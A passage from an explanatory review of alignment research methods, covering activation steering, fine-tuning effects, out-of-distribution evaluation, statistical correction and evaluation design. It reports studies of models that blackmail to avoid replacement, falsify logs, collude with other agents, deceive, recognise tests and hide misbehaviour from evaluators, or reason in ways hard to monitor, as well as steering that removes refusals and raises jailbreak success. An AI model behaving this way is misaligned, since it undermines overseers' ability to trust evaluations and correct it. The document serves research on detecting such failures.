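Developers can also build some forms of steering into a model's parameters, so that nothing needs to happen when the model runs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the effect survives further training. In five models, they removed the direction for refusing harmful requests or strengthened the one for brief answers, and then tuned the models on ordinary data. The table shows averages over the five models:

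| Measure | Original | After steering | After later supervised tuning | After later RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised tuning undid 69% of the effect on refusal, even though only about 0.1% of the examples contained refusals. The averages for brevity combine very different results. Two of the five models lost most or all of the effect under supervised tuning, while the other three kept it. The supervised and RLHF runs used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that RLHF generally undoes less of the effect.

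On average, later training reversed only 0.4% of the change to the parameters, but the models had learned another way to refuse. Checking that the edit is still in place therefore doesn't confirm that steering still works, so developers have to test the behaviour again after any further tuning.

#### Side effects

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used steering to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering reduced these refusals, and the models kept their general abilities and still largely refused plainly harmful requests. But jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded much more often, even when the researchers chose the steering direction to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

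To reduce such damage, *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of one layer with a new component, trained so that steering changes the target behaviour but not a protected one. In the paper's tests, the target was willingness to accept correction, and the protected behaviour was refusing harmful requests. On three safety datasets not used in training, harmful requests succeeded 42.5% of the time with ordinary steering of Gemma-3-4B and 14.4% with the replacement. Developers still have to decide in advance which behaviour to protect.

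### Methods that don't name the trait

Researchers developed two older families of methods, mainly for classifiers, to keep a model from relying on a misleading feature without anyone having to name that feature. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise wolves by the snow in the background.

Invariance methods train on data from several environments, such as photographs from different regions, and look for a rule that works equally well in all of them. If snow appears with wolves in one region but not in another, the classifier should learn to ignore the snow. These methods fail if every training environment has the same misleading pattern, as when every user in the sycophancy data proposes a correct answer.

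Disagreement methods train several classifiers that all fit the labelled photographs but give different answers on new, unlabelled ones. One classifier might rely on snow and another on the animal's shape, and labelling a few of the new photographs shows which to keep. The ensembles of truth probes that Canavan and colleagues tested depend on a similar assumption.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with many of the algorithms designed for new environments. Each method got the same models, data and effort in choosing its settings. Ordinary training did about as well as the best of the specialised algorithms, so much of the progress reported in earlier studies probably came from unequal comparisons.

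Developers now usually start with a model that already behaves acceptably on most tasks, so they can try to preserve that behaviour as well as teach the model the right rule. They can also describe a misleading pattern in words. The ambience experiment poses the same kind of problem as the wolves in the snow, and a sentence in the prompt solved most of it. But a model tuned on one subject may now also misbehave on another.

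Anyone who proposes a new method should still compare it with ordinary tuning done just as carefully. In the study by Azarbal and colleagues, a simple penalty beat more elaborate methods, and Schreiber and Goldstein got much of the benefit from the learning rate and the stopping point.

### Predicting the effect before tuning

Reading training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Tuning another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned.

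In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects without tuning the model. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations at each example's last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions such as "What is your favorite animal?". If the answers change, tuning may change them in the same way.

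They tested this on datasets that looked unrelated to the preference they were designed to instil. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

| Favourite | Original model | Predicted | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. For Reagan, the method got the direction of the change right but not its size. For New York, it predicted a rise when the rate collapsed. The researchers also reported the best result over a range of multiples, but a developer who hasn't tuned the model yet may not know which multiple to trust.

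The prediction took about a fifth of the computing time of tuning for Qwen3-14B, and about a tenth for a Gemma model. That makes it useful as a quick first check, but it can't replace testing the tuned model. It also covers only the behaviours that the test questions cover, so it would miss a fondness for pandas if none of the questions were about animals.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines where misalignment will spread. The researchers measured how far each test prompt was from the tuning data in the original model's activations. In all twelve settings they tried, more distant prompts were less likely to produce misaligned answers after tuning. This fits the results of Dubiński and colleagues, whose triggers resembled the training data. Experimenters can use this distance to choose which prompts to test first, though it doesn't show that distant prompts are safe.

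Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found another warning sign during tuning. Their villainous feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Developers could monitor this feature, but they would have to find it first.

Most of these methods work only if the developers already know something about the failure they want to prevent:

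| Method | What developers need in advance | Must they name the unwanted trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A test that detects the unwanted behaviour | Yes, at least broadly |
| Drift penalty | An original model that behaves well, and examples close to where harm might appear | No, but they must guess where it will appear |
| Selected good examples | Misaligned models to compare with an aligned one | Yes, at least broadly |
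| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that brings out the trait | Yes |
| Concept ablation | A direction that a person has interpreted | Yes |
| Steering | Examples with and without the trait, and related behaviours to protect | Yes |
| Invariance | Several environments in which the misleading pattern varies | No |
| Disagreement | Unlabelled target examples and a few labels | No |
| Prediction from data | The tuning data and questions about the suspected behaviour | Yes |

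## Checking that an improvement holds on distant tasks

Researchers usually report a new method's success on tests they chose, and many of those tests resemble the training data. To support a claim that the gap has closed, they also have to test the tuned model on tasks less like that data. It is best to settle the details of these tests before tuning, when nobody knows which choices would make the result look better.

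### Ranking the tests

The experimenter starts by listing the target tasks in order of their distance from the tuning data. For the French experiment, the list might look like this:

| Distance | Test | What differs from the tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New questions about grammar and definitions | The sentences |
| 1 | Short questions about tone | Also the kind of knowledge |
| 2 | A conversation about the tone of a long letter | Also the length and format |
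| 3 | Sorting a company's French complaints for a manager who hopes few are angry | Also the setting, and a temptation to shade the truth |
| 4 | Assessing Go positions for a player who hopes to be winning | Also the subject |

Each row keeps the earlier changes and adds another, so a drop in performance at one row suggests that the tuning didn't generalize to the change added there. If the order of the rows isn't obvious, the distance between prompts in the original model's activations can help determine it.

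The experimenter should fix the order in advance, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed test was too remote to count. They should also write down the main score for each test, how refusals will be treated, and the margin within which the gap counts as closed. Each distance needs its own floor and ceiling, and its results should be reported separately. If fifteen of twenty tests are at distance 1, the overall average can look good even if the model fails at every other distance.

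Tests used to choose a training method can't also confirm that it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Claude repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to raise the model's benchmark scores. The best score from such a search is partly luck. If 20 methods had no effect and each was measured with a standard error of two points, the best would appear to gain about 3.7 points on average.

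Chen and colleagues therefore tried the strongest methods on a benchmark held out from the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods still worked, which is much better evidence than the scores the search had optimised.

The comparison run should use the same starting point and compute as the run being tested, as in the main experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues. A control like theirs, which uses the same data but a different reward, helps show what caused the improvement.

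### Correcting for many tests

Checking a method at several distances requires many tests, and some will show a difference by chance. If the method has no effect on any of 53 independent tests, the usual 5% threshold will still produce between two and three significant results on average, with a 93% chance of at least one.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to allow for this. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. It then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit, and counts the first k results as significant. In the long run, and under fairly mild conditions, no more than about 5% of the results it accepts should be false.

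Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03 and 0.04, and four above 0.2. Six are below 0.05, but the limits for the first six are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so only the first four count.

A count of the tests that improved is less informative, because it can include changes due to chance. In the health-only experiment, the score for avoiding general misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but the p-value was 0.27, so chance could easily explain the rise. Researchers should check declines for chance in the same way, and name the tests that got worse as well as count them.

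### OpenAI's midtraining study

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of alignment midtraining, which trains a model after pretraining and before RL on documents about AI behaviour. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, film plots and other formats, and in each one an AI chose between good and bad conduct. In one, an AI called Astra reviews code written by another AI and chooses honesty over deception.

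The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised tuning and RL on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. They ended up with similar general abilities.

The table shows how the versions compared at increasing distance from the documents:

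| Test | Good against bad documents | Either against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions on the same scenarios | Good documents better | Good above, bad below |
| Two-choice questions from a textbook | Same order, smaller difference | Good above, bad below |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, one clear difference each way | Equal or better on all seven |
| Agent tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

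Results were mixed on both the chat tests and the agent tests. On the chat tests, the version with good documents was less willing to blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the version with bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On the agent tests, good documents gave the best results on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but the worst on checking long documents. Reporting only the log and collusion results would have made the good documents look like a success.

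The version trained on bad documents was essential to interpreting the chat results. Suppose a chat test gives 60% without documents, 75% with bad ones and 76% with good ones. Without the bad-document result, a reader would attribute the whole 16-point gain to the fictional AIs' good behaviour, when at most one point depends on it. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during RL.

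A fourth version, trained on the same amount of text about an unrelated subject such as gardening, would have helped to test that explanation. The version without documents had about 340 million fewer tokens of training, so comparing it with the others doesn't separate the effect of reading about AI from the effect of more training.

### Why an earlier study found more

The documents came from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, who reported a large positive effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data in two of the versions. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the misaligned one:

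| Text about AI | Questions matched to the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good documents persisted after supervised tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the version with good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text.

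No synthetic documents covered the textbook questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% is real transfer, though only to a similar task. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the training data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with that format. The good documents did not help with a more distant problem, emergent misalignment.

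The kind of test explains most of the disagreement. On Tice and colleagues' questions, OpenAI found the same order as they did, and the difference faded only on other tests of the same models. Model size and later RL can't by themselves explain why the difference faded on some tests and not others, because they were the same for every test. They may explain why OpenAI found a smaller effect even on the original questions.

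Tice and colleagues did no RL on reasoning tasks, and their supervised tuning and DPO included safety examples. In OpenAI's study, further RL changed the scores on distant tests more than the documents did. Later RL on maths and code may weaken what a model learned from the documents, or it may teach all versions of the model habits that matter more.

A larger model was probably already trained on much more text about AI, so a fixed number of documents may change its predictions less. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering, and all three scored much higher on the two-choice questions, which left less room for a difference.

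OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues. The smaller amount may not be the main problem, because Tice and colleagues got a similar result when they added only 500 million tokens at the very end of base-model training. The misaligned choice rate after tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added documents throughout training.

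Researchers could separate the effect of model size from the effect of reasoning RL by training a small and a large model on the same documents, putting a copy of each through reasoning RL, and running the full range of tests on all four models.

Both studies found that training on documents about bad behaviour can improve a model's behaviour. After supervised tuning and DPO, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a model that already represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it. If so, a score taken before later training could even favour the model that ends up behaving worse.

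Tice and colleagues also show how an average can hide larger losses on individual benchmarks. They report that good documents lowered average performance on seven ability benchmarks by two to four points. But for the version with documents throughout training, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. They trained each version only once, so some of this may be random variation.

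Experience at Anthropic also suggests that transfer is often limited. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no failure rate, and the post explains why the team is studying generalisation. But the judgement comes from people who see far more training runs than outsiders do. It also fits the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of the wider audit.

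### One evaluation as evidence about another

It would be convenient if a model that did well on a deception test could be trusted not to cheat at coding. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked how far such inferences hold for OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. They ranked the models on each of many alignment evaluations and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of evaluations. Without ties, this is

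ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The mean rank correlation (ρ) was 0.107. A correlation of about this size arises if the models that come first to fifth on one test come second, fifth, first, fourth and third on another. The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.107 means that the better of two models on one test is also better on the other about 54% of the time.

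The relationship is weak but probably real. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any true relationship, the mean correlation fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases. Noise also weakens measured correlations, so if half the variation between models on each test is noise, a true correlation of about 0.21 will be measured as 0.107.

The average hides groups of evaluations whose scores tend to rise and fall together across models. Jagadeesh and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores and found that the first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. Some common factor therefore seems to affect many of the evaluations, but it doesn't account for more than 70% of the variation.

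The calculation can't show what that factor is. The researchers hypothesise that it is a general tendency to behave well, but it might also be general ability, readiness to refuse or skill at recognising tests, since all of these can change between model generations.

Broader evaluations may better predict results on other tasks. The researchers' own evaluation, which combines seven traits across many subjects, had a mean correlation of 0.25 with the others. It correlated at 0.85 with an internal factuality test and at 0.84 with a deception benchmark, but these are among the highest of many correlations, so chance probably inflated them somewhat.

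One intervention can improve several tests at once, even when their scores correlate only weakly across models. Training on the fifteen traits, for example, improved most of the evaluations. But when the correlation is weak, an experimenter can't measure one test and assume the others improved too. Several tests from one closely related group add little, so it is better to choose tests from different groups.

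### When the model recognises the test

Even distant tests can give the wrong answer if the model detects that they are tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Lindsey's team then used steering to partly suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8%.

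The suppression was only partial, so the rate might have risen further if the model had been completely unaware. Steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, so a good control is to steer it equally strongly in random directions and check that the rate stays low.

A simple calculation shows how recognition can imitate a closed gap. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is m(1 − r). In this invented example, m is 30% both before and after training:

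| | Tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour | Measured misbehaviour if steering halves recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 24% | 27% |
| After training | 90% | 3% | 16.5% |

The measured rate falls by seven-eighths, although the model would behave exactly as before in real use. Steering exposes the problem because it raises the trained model's rate much more than the original's, so experimenters should steer both models.

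Recognizing that it is being tested could also make a model look worse, for instance if it assumes a blackmail scenario is fiction and plays the villain. Evaluators need to measure the size and direction of the effect for each test.

Any training that makes a model think more about AI safety might help it recognise safety tests. OpenAI raises this possibility for alignment midtraining, and it could explain why both kinds of documents improved some chat scores. It would also fit the finding that trait training produced smaller gains on real conversations than on other tests.

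Searching a model's written reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test" helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. This problem is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another approach is to make the test as close as possible to real use. For one of its chat tests, OpenAI took anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which models tended to deceive and had each new model write the next reply. The versions with good and bad documents did about equally well. Real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented scenarios do, but they cover only situations that users have already created. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines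 fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

### When nobody has the answers

All these checks need someone who can recognise a bad answer. Nobody can do that in the uses that worried Christiano most, so failures there may go unnoticed. Failures could also have gone unnoticed in the study by Canavan and colleagues, where the political labels were consistent.

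Experimenters can only approach this case through analogous tasks with known answers, such as the French experiment.

If a method fails on an analogous task, for example by producing coherent but wrong answers about French tone, developers have little reason to trust it on questions that are harder to check. Success on the analogous task is weaker evidence that the method will work on those questions. If a model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of question, including those people can't check.

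An analogy is stronger when it reproduces the reason people can't check the model's answers. Giving the overseers only a dictionary does this better than hiding the labels, because the model can learn which errors can't be caught with a dictionary. The experimenter can also vary how much help the overseers get, starting with no French, then adding a dictionary, then a year of lessons, with experts marking the final answers each time. If the gap stays small even with the weakest overseers, we have more reason to hope that it stays small beyond expert knowledge. If it widens steadily as the overseers get weaker, the method probably depends on their skill.

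Forecasts are another partial test. A model can predict whether a business plan will make money, and the experimenter can check a year later. No pretraining text contains the answer, and no grader can reward it in advance. But this works only for questions whose answers eventually become known, and a model may be more honest about claims that people can soon check.

Nobody knows at what point such extrapolation will break down. *Returning to ARC* argues this about monitoring and about training meant to prevent takeover attempts. According to the post, even optimists expect these methods to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out, and the breakdown seems highly correlated across methods. If so, agreement between several methods is weak reassurance, because the same limit on human judgement could make them all fail at once.

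The distinction also affects how much to expect from automated research. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks because an objective score could show whether a fix worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's flawed judgement lets errors through.

### Questions to ask of a paper

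1. What is the most distant test, and is the confidence interval for the gap there within a margin the researchers set beforehand?
2. Did the researchers choose the tests before seeing results, and did they keep some out of the search for a method?
3. Did the comparison model have the same starting point and compute, and did another control use similar data with different content or a different reward?
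4. How many tests did the researchers run, and which results remain significant after correction? Do they hold across repeated training runs?
5. Which scores got worse? Check individual abilities and refusals as well as averages.
6. Did the researchers test the model after all the training it will go through before release?
7. Could the model have recognised the tests, and does the improvement persist in real conversations or when steering suppresses that recognition?
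8. If people will use the model where nobody can check it, did the overseers in the experiment face a similar handicap?
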